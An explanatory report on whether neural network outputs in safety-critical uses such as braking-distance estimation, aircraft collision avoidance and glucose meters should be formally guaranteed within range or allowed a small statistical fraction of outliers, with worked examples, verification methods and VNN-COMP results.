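# Guaranteeing every output of a safety-relevant neural network or tolerating a small fraction of outliers

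## What an output range requirement says and three ways to state it

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm adjusts the weights until the function reproduces a collection of examples well enough. Engineers use such networks, or propose to use them, to estimate a vehicle's braking distance, advise a pilot whose aircraft is closing on another, or turn the raw signal of a glucose sensor into a reading. The network receives a list of numbers (the input) and returns one or a few numbers (the output), and a person or machine acts on the result.

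The output range of a network is the set of values its output can take over all the inputs it may receive. Some output values are harmful by themselves. *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples, an output that commands a car's throttle beyond its rated limits and one that locks a robotic arm. An output range requirement therefore sets a permitted range that the output has to stay within. An outlier here is any output outside that range, even if it is a common value. The open question is whether such a requirement should rule out every outlier or tolerate a small fraction of them.

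### Limits on the output and limits on the error

"Within range" can mean two things. It can mean that the output stays within fixed limits, as when a throttle command must lie between 0 and 100%. It can also mean that the error, the difference between the output and a correct value, stays within a limit, as when an estimated braking distance must be within two metres of the real one. A network can meet either requirement and fail the other. A braking-distance network that outputs 40 metres for every input always stays between 0 and 200 metres, but its estimates are useless. A throttle network whose error never exceeds one percentage point can still output 100.5%.

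An error limit requires a correct value to compare against, which is often unavailable. The textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) points out that there is no mathematical definition of correctly recognising a cat, so proving an image-recognition network fully correct is unrealistic, but one can still specify particular properties it should have. A fixed limit on the output is about the simplest such property.

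Sometimes the correct output is known from a model of the world. In *Correctness Verification of Neural Networks*, Yang and Rinard (2019) imagined a camera above an idealised road. A formula produces the 32-by-32-pixel image that the camera would take from each position, and the network has to recover the camera's sideways offset and viewing angle from that image. The correct answer is known because the image is generated from the position. Yang and Rinard divided the positions into small tiles. If the true value within a tile lies between l and u, and the network's output lies between l′ and u′, the error there is at most the larger of u′ − l and u − l′. The largest of these bounds over all tiles limits the error everywhere. They called this the first verification that a network is correct, within a tolerance, for every input of interest. However, those inputs are pictures of a flat road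 with three painted lines under a black sky, so the bound does not apply to a photograph with a pedestrian in it.

In other cases the correct value comes from another computation. A surrogate is a small network that engineers train to imitate a slower or larger reference model or table. ACAS X, a family of aircraft collision avoidance systems, keeps its decision logic in a large numeric table that strains the storage of certified avionics hardware. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, 2019) explains that a network can compress this table. *Overestimation learning with guarantees* (Gauffriau, Malgouyres and Ducoffe, 2021) considers quantities such as braking distance, where an underestimate can kill and a modest overestimate only reduces performance. Its requirement is one-sided: surrogate(x) ≥ f(x) for every x in the domain, where f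 is the reference model. The proof assumes that f never decreases when an input increases. A surrogate also inherits the errors of its reference, so one that always overestimates a faulty braking model may still underestimate the real braking distance.

The two requirements are mathematically similar. If r(x) is the reference, the error f(x) − r(x) is itself a function of the input, and an error limit is a fixed limit on that function. A benchmark in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), the report on a contest between verification tools, uses this to test whether a neural controller's output stays within the output of a simpler linear model plus a margin. The contest's file format could not express a limit that varies with the input, so the benchmark's designers added a connection that carries the inputs through to the output, where the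 tool can compare them. Everything below applies to both requirements, with f standing for the output or the error.

### A network small enough to work out by hand

Take a network with two inputs and one output:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), with x1 and x2 each in [0, 1].

A rectified linear unit (ReLU) leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The sum x1 + x2 is never negative here, so its ReLU changes nothing. The other ReLU's output depends on which input is larger. If x1 ≥ x2, it returns x1 − x2, and y = (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2x2. If x1 < x2, it returns zero, and y = x1 + x2. The true range of y is therefore [0, 2], with the minimum when x2 = 0 and the maximum when both inputs equal 1.

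Now let the permitted range be [0, 1.8]. The outliers come from a small corner of the unit square near the point (1, 1):

- Where x1 ≥ x2, an outlier needs 2x2 > 1.8, so x2 > 0.9. These points form a triangle with two sides of length 0.1 and an area of 0.1 × 0.1 / 2 = 0.005.
- Where x1 < x2, an outlier needs x1 + x2 > 1.8. The line x1 + x2 = 1.8 cuts a triangle of area 0.2 × 0.2 / 2 = 0.02 off the corner of the square, and half of that triangle, 0.01, lies on the side where x1 < x2.

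The total is 0.015. The square has an area of 1, so 1.5% of outputs exceed 1.8.

Converting area to a percentage assumes that every point of the square is equally likely. The 1.5% therefore depends on the input distribution, which describes how often each input occurs, as well as on the input domain, which is the set of inputs that the requirement covers (here the whole square). The range [0, 2] depends only on the domain. Suppose that in service both inputs always lay between 0.8 and 1, spread evenly. That region has an area of 0.04 and contains all the outliers, so for the same network and limits their share would be 0.015 / 0.04 = 37.5%.

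In aviation and driving, the input domain derives from the operational design domain, the set of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Developers of self-driving cars tend to build the operational design domain from scenarios. For aircraft, *Data-centric Operational Design Domain Characterization for Machine Learning-based Aeronautical Products* (2023) proposes defining it with explicit parameters instead. The concept is central to the certification guidelines that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency is developing for AI-based systems. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) says that developers have no further guidance on how to define an operational design domain, and offers a tabular language for doing so.

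### The three criteria

Write X for the input domain, C for the permitted range and ∈ for "lies in".

A **strict guarantee** is a proof that f(x) ∈ C for all x ∈ X.

A **statistical criterion** requires P(f(x) ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε, shown with confidence 1 − δ. P is the probability when x follows the input distribution, and ε is the largest tolerated fraction of outliers.

A **tiered criterion** has a narrow inner range and a wider outer one. It requires P(f(x) ∈ inner range) ≥ 1 − ε, and f(x) ∈ outer range for all x ∈ X. A softer version also allows a fraction of outputs far smaller than ε to fall outside the outer range.

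| Criterion | Requirement on the example | Result with uniform inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | every output in [0, 1.8] | fails: the input (1, 1) gives 2 |
| Statistical, ε = 2% | at least 98% of outputs in [0, 1.8] | passes: 98.5% are |
| Tiered, ε = 2% | at least 98% in [0, 1.8] and every output in [0, 2] | passes |

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates home glucose meters, recommends a tiered accuracy rule for them. Its *Self-Monitoring Blood Glucose Test Systems for Over-the-Counter Use* (2020) describes the evidence manufacturers should submit. According to MDedge's *Performance Requirements for Glucometer Systems*, the guidance calls for at least 95% of readings to fall within ±15% of a reference value and at least 99% within ±20%. Neither tier limits how far the remaining 1% of readings may stray.

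A strict guarantee requires more than a statistical criterion with ε set to zero. If the permitted range is every value from 0 up to, but not including, 2, only the input (1, 1) gives an output outside it. A single point has no area, so under uniform inputs the probability of an outlier is exactly zero, yet the strict guarantee still fails. The difference can matter in practice because real inputs don't always spread smoothly over the square. For example, two sensors that saturate at full scale would repeatedly send (1, 1).

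Conversely, a failed strict check is not very informative. Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas (2019), in *Probabilistic Verification and Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks via Semidefinite Programming*, compare the strict and probabilistic forms and note that the strict one gives a yes or a no without quantifying the proportion of inputs that fail. For [0, 1.8] the answer is no, and it would still be no if half the outputs exceeded 1.8. The probabilistic form does not protect against an attacker who could set x1 and x2, because the attacker would choose (1, 1) every time. *Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019), which defines robustness as holding with probability at least 1 − ε under a real-world input distribution, considers only settings without an adversary.

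### The tolerated fraction and the confidence

ε and δ are both small numbers, and it is easy to run them together. ε is a property that the network has to have in use: at most this share of inputs may give outliers. δ is a property of the test: the chance that unlucky samples lead the tester to a false statement about the network.

Suppose the requirement allows outliers on at most 1% of inputs. The example network exceeds 1.8 on 1.5% of its inputs, so it should fail. A tester draws 100 random inputs and accepts the network if none of them gives an outlier. The probability of wrongly accepting the network is 0.985 to the power of 100, or about 22%. With 500 draws, it falls to about 0.05%. Drawing more inputs makes the test more reliable without changing the network's outlier rate.

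Statisticians have long combined the two numbers in a tolerance interval, which the ISO standard *Statistical interpretation of data* defines as an interval that includes at least a specified proportion of a population with a specified confidence level. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (2023) applies this idea to neural networks. It estimates the output range from the smallest and largest outputs among n sampled inputs. A 1942 result by the statistician Samuel Wilks gives the n needed for that range to contain the outputs of a fraction 1 − ε of further inputs with confidence 1 − δ.

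Leaving out δ can be misleading. Conformal prediction, a popular way to attach error margins to a model's predictions, uses calibration samples to choose a margin that should contain the true value in, for instance, 90% of cases. That 90% is an average over all the calibration sets one might have drawn, so the margin from a single set may cover less. In *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets*, Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues (2025) calculated that with 100 calibration samples, around 46% of margins cover less than 90% of cases, and around 10% cover less than 86%. They propose fixing a minimum coverage and a confidence of reaching it, which amounts to specifying both ε and δ.

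δ is needed only when ε is estimated by sampling. The area calculation above gave 1.5% directly. *Exact Upper and Lower Bounds for the Output Distribution of Neural Networks* (Kofnov, Kapla and colleagues, 2025) does something similar for general feedforward networks. Given the distribution of the inputs, its method computes guaranteed bounds on the probability that the output stays below each value, which gives a proved limit on ε.

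It is still a limit for one assumed distribution. *Verifying the Outputs of PDE Solvers* (Dovelos, 2026) shows what can happen when inputs depart from that distribution, using surrogates of a simulation of the electric field around an electrode in heart tissue. On inputs outside the training range, conformal intervals with a nominal 90% coverage contained the true value in none of 14 tests. Proven error bounds, computed for each prediction by a separate program, remained valid on those inputs, but their width grew from at most 0.0021% to between 0.3% and 25%. These results come from 14 tests on one physics problem, and the bounds cover error relative to the stated physical model.

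### Sound bounds

An engineer can find the true range of a two-input network by hand. For larger networks even simple properties are hard to prove, so a strict guarantee usually relies on a sound bound, which is a computed limit that the true output can never exceed but that may be wider than necessary. The crudest method bounds each part of the formula separately. In the example, ReLU(x1 + x2) lies in [0, 2] and ReLU(x1 − x2) lies in [0, 1], so their difference lies in [−1, 2]. The upper end of that interval is exact, but the lower end is 1 too low because the method does not account for both terms containing the same x1 and x2. This calculation therefore cannot prove that every output stays above −0.5, even though the network meets that requirement.

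Researchers therefore ask for tightness as well as soundness. Dutta and colleagues require each end of the interval to lie within a chosen distance of the true extreme. *Optimized Piecewise Affine Abstractions of Neural Networks with Learnable Activation Functions* (2026) seeks the tightest range that covers every output.

The largest output found in testing is no substitute for the true maximum, because it can be lower. *Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) documents the resulting failures in networks that compute on encrypted data. These networks replace the activation function with a polynomial that is precise on an interval such as [−3, 3] and diverges rapidly outside it. Developers estimate the interval they need from samples, and some double it to be safe. Even the doubled intervals missed some values, and the network then failed catastrophically. A computed maximum can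 also be too low. *Worst-case Nonlinear Regression with Error Bounds* (2026) trains surrogates with guaranteed worst-case errors, but the guarantee depends on an optimiser finding the true largest error, and that search scales poorly with the number of inputs.

### What calculation can settle and what it cannot

Much of the choice of criterion depends on technical questions that have right answers, even if some take a lot of computation to find: whether [0, 2] contains every output, how wide a sound bound is, what share of outputs exceeds 1.8 under a given distribution, and how many samples bring δ below 1%. Whether the inputs in service follow the assumed distribution is also a factual question, though there may be little evidence to answer it.

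Someone has to choose the 2% of outliers tolerated in the example, because no calculation produces it. The choice depends on how an output of 1.9 would affect people. Sánchez-Domínguez and colleagues leave both the minimum coverage and the confidence to an assessment of each use case. Participants in a US National Science Foundation workshop, reported in *Science of Safe AI* (2025), agreed that the degree of harm depends on context. In their example, a robot that spills water in a laboratory does less harm than one that spills it in the home of somebody who needs assistance.

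Some parts of an output range requirement combine facts with judgments. A throttle's rated limit is a fact about hardware, whereas the ±15% for a glucose meter reflects a judgment about how wrong a reading can be before it endangers a patient. The input domain X also involves both. Engineers can measure how a braking network behaves in heavy snow, but whether the vehicle has to drive in it is a product decision. Leaving snow out of X may make a strict guarantee easier to prove, but it makes no one safer unless something also keeps the vehicle off the road when it snows.

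## The case for guaranteeing every output

Engineers who want a strict guarantee argue that testing covers only the inputs somebody tried. Even the two-input example network, with x1 and x2 stored as ordinary 32-bit numbers between 0 and 1, has about 10^18 possible inputs. Trying them all at a million tests a second would take some 36,000 years. In *Over-estimation guarantees for Surrogate Neural Networks for Braking Distance Estimation*, a talk on work at the aircraft maker Airbus, Ducoffe (2022) cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's point that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent.

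Gauffriau and colleagues make a similar argument against the usual guarantees of machine learning, which limit the risk, or average loss. Limiting an average "does not exclude failures". For uses such as estimating a resource that an aircraft needs for a critical action, they expect certification authorities to reject any method that might underestimate.

A statistical criterion also requires an input distribution, which a proof does not, and Ducoffe lists some problems with choosing one. If an engineer assumes that inputs are spread evenly over the domain, the result depends on where the domain's edges lie. Certification authorities want a wide domain, and one surrogate may serve several kinds of operation. In the example network, keeping the inputs in one corner of the square raised the share of outliers from 1.5% to 37.5%. A proof that every output lies in [0, 2] holds for any distribution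 over the square.

Dutta and colleagues want to find out-of-range outputs while the system is still being designed. Catching them in service, as the safety nets discussed later do, requires runtime monitoring, which they say can add significant overhead and may not leave a graceful way to recover. Airbus already uses formal verification to rule out errors such as overflows and divisions by zero in critical embedded software, and Ducoffe presents neural networks as the next thing to verify.

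### How much testing misses

The strength of the first argument depends on how hard the bad inputs are to find. The annual contest VNN-COMP offers some evidence. Each problem, called an instance, consists of a network, a region of inputs and a property. A tool has to prove that the property holds throughout the region or return a counterexample, an input in the region that violates the property.

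SobolBox, an entrant in the 2025 neural network verification competition, returns "safe" verdicts without proving them. It samples the input region evenly, searches from the most promising samples for the extreme outputs, and returns "safe" if the extremes it finds satisfy the property. Its developer describes these verdicts as high-confidence but unsound. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that SobolBox returned "safe" for 795 of the 1,080 instances in a sentence-classification benchmark. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 433 of them safe and found counterexamples for the other 647, so at least 362 of SobolBox's "safe" verdicts were wrong.

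SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool in the 2026 contest, looks for violations by following the network's gradient, the direction in which the output changes fastest. According to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, it found all 662 known violations in that year's version of the sentence benchmark. But it found none in SoundnessBench, which the α,β-CROWN team designed with planted violations that gradient searches tend to miss, while α,β-CROWN found 45. Planted violations are close to a worst case for testing, and it is unclear how often ordinary training produces similar ones.

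### Proving a lower limit for the example

The example network computes y = ReLU(x1 + x2) − ReLU(x1 − x2), and its true minimum is 0. An engineer who does not know the minimum might want to prove a lower bound on y.

**Interval propagation** passes a lower and an upper limit through the network one operation at a time. As shown earlier, it gives −1.

**Linear relaxation** keeps track of x1 and x2 by replacing each ReLU with straight lines that enclose it. The difference x1 − x2 lies between −1 and 1. Over that interval the graph of the ReLU is flat up to zero and then rises to 1, so the straight line from (−1, 0) to (1, 1) never falls below it:

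ReLU(x1 − x2) ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2.

The sum x1 + x2 is never negative, so its ReLU needs no relaxation. Subtracting the largest possible value of the second term gives

y ≥ (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2 + 1) / 2 = x1/2 + 3x2/2 − 1/2.

The right-hand side is smallest when both inputs are 0, where it equals −0.5. This is still too low, but only half as far off as the interval bound. CROWN, the method α,β-CROWN is named after, applies the same idea to every layer of a large network. The line underneath a ReLU can have any slope between 0 and 1, and a refinement called α-CROWN searches for the slopes that give the tightest bound.

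Splitting removes the remaining error. As shown earlier, y equals 2x2 where x1 ≥ x2, and x1 + x2 elsewhere. Neither expression can be negative, so 0 is a proved lower limit, and y equals 0 at the input (0, 0).

### Branch and bound

Verifiers combine the last two steps in a procedure called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound for the whole region, and if the bound meets the requirement, the proof is finished. If the verifier finds an input that violates the requirement, it returns that input as a counterexample. Otherwise it splits the region and repeats the procedure on each piece. It can split by input values or by whether the number entering a particular ReLU is positive or negative.

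Suppose the requirement is that y never falls below −0.3. The linear relaxation gives −0.5 for the whole square, which settles nothing. Cutting the square into four quarters with sides of 0.5 is enough:

- Where x1 ≥ 0.5 ≥ x2, the difference x1 − x2 is never negative, so y = 2x2 exactly and the bound is 0.
- Where x1 ≤ 0.5 ≤ x2, the second ReLU always returns zero, so y = x1 + x2 and the bound is 0.5.
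- In the quarter near (1, 1), the relaxation gives 0.75.
- In the quarter near (0, 0), it gives −0.25.

All four bounds are above −0.3, which completes the proof. The same method would never finish proving that y ≥ 0, because the square touching (0, 0) has a bound of minus half its side, however small the squares become. Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 instead proves that y ≥ 0 with two pieces.

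| Method | Proved lower limit for y |
|---|---|
| Interval propagation | −1 |
| Linear relaxation | −0.5 |
| Linear relaxation on four quarters | −0.25 |
| Splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 | 0 (exact) |

When a bound is too loose, a verifier can keep splitting the problem into smaller cases, so the objection that sound bounds are too loose to be useful becomes a serious objection about computing time. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases. The ACAS Xu networks, a much-studied set that imitates an aircraft collision avoidance table, have 300 neurons each, which allows up to 2^300 cases, or about 10^90. Splitting the input ranges instead is also impractical when there are many inputs, since halving the range of each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image would produce 2^3072 pieces. Ducoffe lists the number of inputs and the depth of the network as the two causes of loose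 bounds.

Dutta and colleagues divided the work differently. Their algorithm climbs from a random input to a nearby peak of the output, then uses an optimisation solver to check whether any input gives an output higher than the peak by some small step. In the example, the climb reaches (1, 1), where y = 2, and the solver checks whether y can reach 2.01. It cannot, so 2.01 is a proved upper limit. If it could, the algorithm would start climbing again from the new input. The solver represents each ReLU with a variable that can only be 0 or 1, so the hard part of the problem is the same as in branch and bound. In 2017 the algorithm handled networks of up to 1,500 neurons.

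### Why no method is fast on every network

Dutta and colleagues cite earlier work showing that proving even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. No known algorithm solves an NP-complete problem quickly in every case, and a fast algorithm for one such problem would give fast algorithms for all of them.

A VNN-COMP benchmark called SAT ReLU turns logical formulas such as "(A or B or C) and (not A or B or D)" into neural networks. Deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies such a formula is a standard NP-complete problem. A ReLU can check one bracket. With 1 for true and 0 for false, ReLU(1 − A − B − C) equals 1 if all three are false and 0 otherwise. The benchmark's designer, Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester, builds a network whose first output reaches 1 only for inputs that satisfy the formula, and whose second output is positive if any input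 is not exactly 0 or 1. The formula then has a solution exactly when the network's outputs can reach certain values.

If NP-complete problems have no fast general solution, as most computer scientists believe, this result means that no verification method can be fast on every network. A particular network may still be quick to verify. In 2026 four tools solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances, with formulas of up to 100 variables. Engineers can also choose a small network or train one so that its bounds are tight.

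### Complete and incomplete verifiers

Given enough time, a complete verifier always ends with a proof or a counterexample, while an incomplete one may also return "unknown". Linear relaxation alone is incomplete and cannot decide whether y stays above −0.3. Splitting on the sign of every ReLU's input makes it complete.

Ducoffe gives running times for both kinds of method on three ACAS Xu networks. The task was to check 304,000 boxes of inputs for local robustness, meaning that the network's advice stays the same under small changes to the input.

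| Network label | Boxes proved by the incomplete method | Time, incomplete | Time, complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| reluplex | 74.01% | 15 minutes | 198 hours |
| corners | 84.13% | 8 minutes | 9 hours |
| adversarial | 69.83% | 7 minutes | 4 hours 20 minutes |

For the first network, the complete method took almost 800 times as long as the incomplete one, the largest ratio among the three networks. For the third network, the ratio was about 37. The complete method's running time is also hard to predict. The third network had the smallest share of easy boxes but the quickest complete run. The incomplete method left 26% of the first network's boxes, about 79,000, undecided, and these may include real violations as well as boxes where the property holds. The obvious policy is to run the incomplete method first and use the complete one only on the boxes left undecided.

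Completeness also restricts the design of the network. Ducoffe notes that complete methods work only for activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU, but that developers who use SCADE, a toolset for embedded control software, often choose softsign, a smooth S-shaped function. Incomplete methods can handle both kinds of function.

A proof can cover a surrogate network's error as well as its output, as in the case of braking distance. The network must not underestimate the reference model, whose output rises with speed. Within a box of inputs, the reference therefore cannot exceed its value at the box's highest corner. If the network's proved lower limit for the box is above that value, the network never underestimates the reference anywhere in the box. The verifier can split the box to tighten the limits on the network's output without running the reference model again. Ducoffe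 also wants the network's estimate to move in the right direction when certain inputs change. Checking that separate property exactly, with an off-the-shelf optimisation solver, took less than 10 hours on a laptop.

### What verifiers can prove now

VNN-COMP, a competition for neural network verification tools, gives a tool 10 points for a correct proof or valid counterexample, nothing for a timeout or "unknown", and minus 150 for a wrong answer, so one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost, and the time limits for a benchmark may add up to about six hours.

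In 2025 eight teams entered and one withdrew. The regular track had 16 benchmarks that at least half of the participants had voted for, and an extended track had nine. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. α,β-CROWN won by solving 2,575 of the 2,699 regular instances, or 95%. In 2026 the regular track grew to 3,373 instances and included most of the previous year's extended benchmarks. α,β-CROWN won again, solving 3,164 instances, or 94%, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

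Most of the proofs needed more than linear relaxation. SuperSimple, which relies on relaxation without branch and bound, proved 544 instances in 2026.

The winner's 2026 results vary a good deal with the kind of network:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| Remaining life of aircraft parts | 60,000 to 262,000 | 400 to 800 | 62 of 62 |
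| Power grid settings | 4,000 to 680,000 | 22 to 402 | 68 of 69 |
| TinyImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 177 of 200 |
| Traffic signs | 0.9 to 1.7 million | 2,700 to 12,000 | 36 of 45, all counterexamples |

The top rows are the closest to this report's subject. Some instances in the aircraft-parts benchmark, which Collins Aerospace contributed, require the predicted remaining life to lie in an expected range for all inputs within given limits. Seven tools solved every instance of that benchmark. The original verification runs for ACAS Xu took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Three tools now solve all 186 ACAS Xu instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

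The larger network sizes can overstate what has been proved. In 2025, α,β-CROWN solved all 18 instances for VGGNet16, the image classifier with 138 million parameters, but each instance covers only small changes to one photograph, sometimes to a single pixel. In another benchmark, the proofs cover camera movements of about a hundredth of a millimetre. A proof also doesn't establish whether the inputs it covers resemble those the network meets in service. Proofs over an entire operating region mostly involve networks with a handful of inputs. One benchmark for control systems, for example, requires a property to hold throughout the state space, and its networks have two to six inputs and at most a few thousand parameters.

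Verifiers can also leave some instances undecided. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University ran α,β-CROWN on 60,000 robustness checks for image classifiers that had been trained to be easy to verify, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per check. About 5% of the checks timed out, and for one of the wider networks 14% did. An engineer who needs every instance decided cannot ignore these timeouts, although there may well be none for a surrogate with six inputs.

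### A probabilistic entrant

One regular entrant, NNV from Vanderbilt University, includes a method based on conformal prediction, which its developers acknowledge gives only probabilistic guarantees. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as a complement to sound analysis for problems where a deterministic proof is infeasible.

The contest's rules did not treat such verdicts separately. In 2025 NNV came first on CIFAR-100, a benchmark of 200 image-classification instances, by returning "holds" for 190 of them and receiving the usual 10 points for each. α,β-CROWN had proved 100 of the instances and found counterexamples for 29. At most 171 could therefore hold, so at least 19 of NNV's verdicts were wrong. Kaulen and colleagues do not say which of NNV's methods produced them.

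The 2025 report also contains an alternative scoring, in which the organisers did count 19 of these verdicts as wrong. NNV's score on the benchmark fell from 1,900 to −1,140, and NNV dropped from fifth to sixth place overall. The alternative scoring was meant to allow for rounding differences between machines, not to address probabilistic methods. The organisers had found that a counterexample could violate the property on the tool's hardware but not on theirs, so the alternative accepted counterexamples that missed violating the property by no more than 0.000001.

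A sampling method can be right by its own standard and still lose points in VNN-COMP, which tests only whether a property holds for every input in a region. If one image in a thousand within a region is misclassified, a method that reports "at most 1% of images in this region are misclassified" is correct, but the claim that no image is misclassified is false. In 2026, NNV returned 93 proofs and 12 counterexamples on the CIFAR-100 benchmark, with no wrong answers.

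### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

Most verifiers model a network's arithmetic as exact, but computers round after nearly every operation. For example, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3 in standard double-precision arithmetic. So a network proven never to output more than 0.3 may exceed that limit by a tiny amount on the actual device.

The contest's organisers have struggled with how to treat small misses, because tolerating them can make contradictory answers both count as correct. One tool can prove the original property while another finds an input that violates it only after the limits are moved by the tolerance. Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the stated limits exactly. If its output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but other tools that returned a proof are not penalised. The organisers call this a compromise,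 because their reference computation also rounds.

Engineers can often deal with rounding errors in an output range requirement by proving a stricter limit than the requirement sets. If a throttle command must stay below 100% and the proved limit is 99%, rounding errors of a millionth do not matter. Engineers still have to bound the rounding error, but a loose bound is usually enough. Some tools also account for rounding themselves. The developers of PyRAT, which came third in both years, say that its results remain sound under floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor. Ducoffe raises the wider problem that verification tools analyse a high-level description of the network, and nothing guarantees that a proved property still holds after engineers translate that description into embedded code.

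Bugs in the verifiers seem to be a more serious worry. In 2025 all 50 SoundnessBench instances had a planted violation, so no correct tool could prove any of them. NeuralSAT still reported 12 as proved and CORA reported 18. The main scoring awarded points for these results, but under the alternative scoring the tools' counts of wrong answers rose by exactly 12 and 18. In 2026 NeuralSAT had 94 incorrect results and α,β-CROWN had one, although this tally also includes missing or invalid counterexamples, which are less dangerous than false proofs.

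The second-placed tool in 2026, Vibecheck, had no incorrect results. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool, and it solved 3,108 instances, only 56 fewer than the winner. Verifiers evidently now take much less work to build, which makes it easier to check one with another. A stronger safeguard would be for each verifier to output a proof that a small separate program can check, which the organisers name as a longer-term goal.

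### What the guarantee costs in accuracy

Overestimation learning, the method of Gauffriau and colleagues, builds the guarantee into training, so that no verifier is needed afterwards. It covers the domain with boxes and requires the network's output at the lowest corner of each box to be at least the reference value at the highest corner. They call these requirements majoring points. The network must also be non-decreasing, which they ensure by using no negative weights and an activation that never decreases. For any input x in a box with lowest corner a and highest corner b, it follows that

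network(x) ≥ network(a) ≥ reference(b) ≥ reference(x).

Checking a finite list of corners thus proves the requirement for every input, provided that the reference really is non-decreasing.

How much the network has to overestimate depends on the size of the boxes. Suppose the reference braking distance in metres is the speed squared divided by 20, with speed in metres per second. For a box from 20 to 30 m/s, the network has to output at least 45 metres at 20 m/s, where the reference distance is 20 metres. For a box from 20 to 21 m/s, it has to output at least 22.05 metres. But with several inputs, the number of boxes grows quickly as they get narrower.

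Gauffriau and colleagues tested the method on a heavy aircraft simulation with six inputs. They measured the root mean square error, a kind of average in which large errors count for more:

| Network | Error | Test outputs that did not underestimate | Proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.3 | 65.1% | no |
| Ordinary training on targets raised by 300 | 302.6 | 100% | no |
| Majoring points on a regular grid | 309.3 | 100% | yes |
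| Majoring points adapted to a data set | 445.7 | not given | yes |

Ducoffe's talk compares errors of 445.7 and 3.3, which makes a proof seem to add more error than it does. The network with an error of 3.3 underestimated about a third of the time, so it was unusable for this purpose. The guaranteed grid version had an error only about 2% larger than the network with targets raised by 300, which overestimated every test output but came with no proof. Most of the added error came from the safety margin. A smaller margin might have passed the same test, and Airbus's shifted surrogate, described in the next section, is a statistical method for finding the smallest one that does.

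The margin was large partly because the grid was coarse. With six inputs, 150,000 points allow only about seven steps per input. The average gap between the required value and the true one was 262.7 on this grid, which accounts for most of the 309.3. On an artificial problem with one input, where a fine grid needs few points, the guaranteed network was more accurate than an ordinary network trained on targets raised by 0.5. Its error was 0.23, against 0.59 for the ordinary network, which still underestimated 0.5% of test points.

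Image classifiers show a similar trade-off. In Kaulen's experiment, a network trained to withstand changes of up to 2 brightness steps out of 255 in every pixel classified 83.5% of ordinary test images correctly. The version trained to withstand 8 steps classified 57.2% correctly.

Gauffriau and colleagues judged the errors in the aircraft simulation acceptable. The aircraft compares the output with a threshold before taking an action, so overestimates make it act less often, but it still acts only when doing so is safe. Developers can also use proofs to recover some of the accuracy. Ducoffe proved upper and lower limits on the error of a braking-distance network that was not forced to be non-decreasing, and found the network highly conservative. If developers prove that a network overestimates by at least 40 metres everywhere in the domain, they can subtract 40 metres from every output and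 keep the guarantee.

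## The case for tolerating a small fraction of outliers

Engineers who prefer a statistical criterion see no reason to demand more of a neural network than of the machine's other parts, including the sensor that supplies its input. A brake actuator or a pressure sensor has a failure rate, and designers build the rest of the system to cope with it.

One weakness of the comparison is that an actuator breaks at an unpredictable moment, whereas a network always gives the same output for the same input. The network's failure rate is therefore the rate at which bad inputs occur, and an aircraft that lands on the same awkward runway every morning could get the same outlier each time.

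Rare or impossible inputs can also decide whether a network meets a strict limit. If x1 and x2 in the example network were two readings that are never both high in service, no outlier would occur, but the network would still fail the strict criterion for [0, 1.8] over the whole square. The engineer would then have to widen the range, retrain the network or justify a smaller domain. Nuclear engineers have dealt with a similar problem in reactor simulations. *Confirmation of Wilks’ Method with TRACE Modeling of BWR Spray Cooling* (Mui and Kozlowski, 2017) describes the industry's shift from overly conservative models to "best estimate plus uncertainty", in which analysts run a realistic simulation many times with randomly varied inputs and base the safety limit on the spread of results.

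Sampling is also easy to apply, since the tester only has to run the network. The supplier can keep the weights secret, and the activation function can have any shape. If the tester runs the compiled code on the actual device, the test also covers the rounding and translation errors that most verifiers leave out. A larger network does not need more samples. In *Probably Approximately Global Robustness Certification* (2025), the required sample size does not depend on the number of inputs, the number of classes or the learning algorithm.

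### A test that allows no outliers

The simplest statistical test is the one from the earlier example, which accepts the network if none of n independent draws from the input distribution gives an outlier. To find the n it needs, suppose that the network's true outlier rate is above ε. Each draw then avoids an outlier with probability below 1 − ε, and all n draws avoid one with probability below (1 − ε)^n. The tester wants this chance of wrongly accepting the network to be at most δ:

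(1 − ε)^n ≤ δ.

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − ε) ≤ ln δ. Since ln(1 − ε) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − ε).

| Tolerated fraction ε | Confidence 1 − δ | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 59 |
| 5% | 99% | 90 |
| 2% | 95% | 149 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 1% | 99% | 459 |
| 0.1% | 99.9% | 6,905 |

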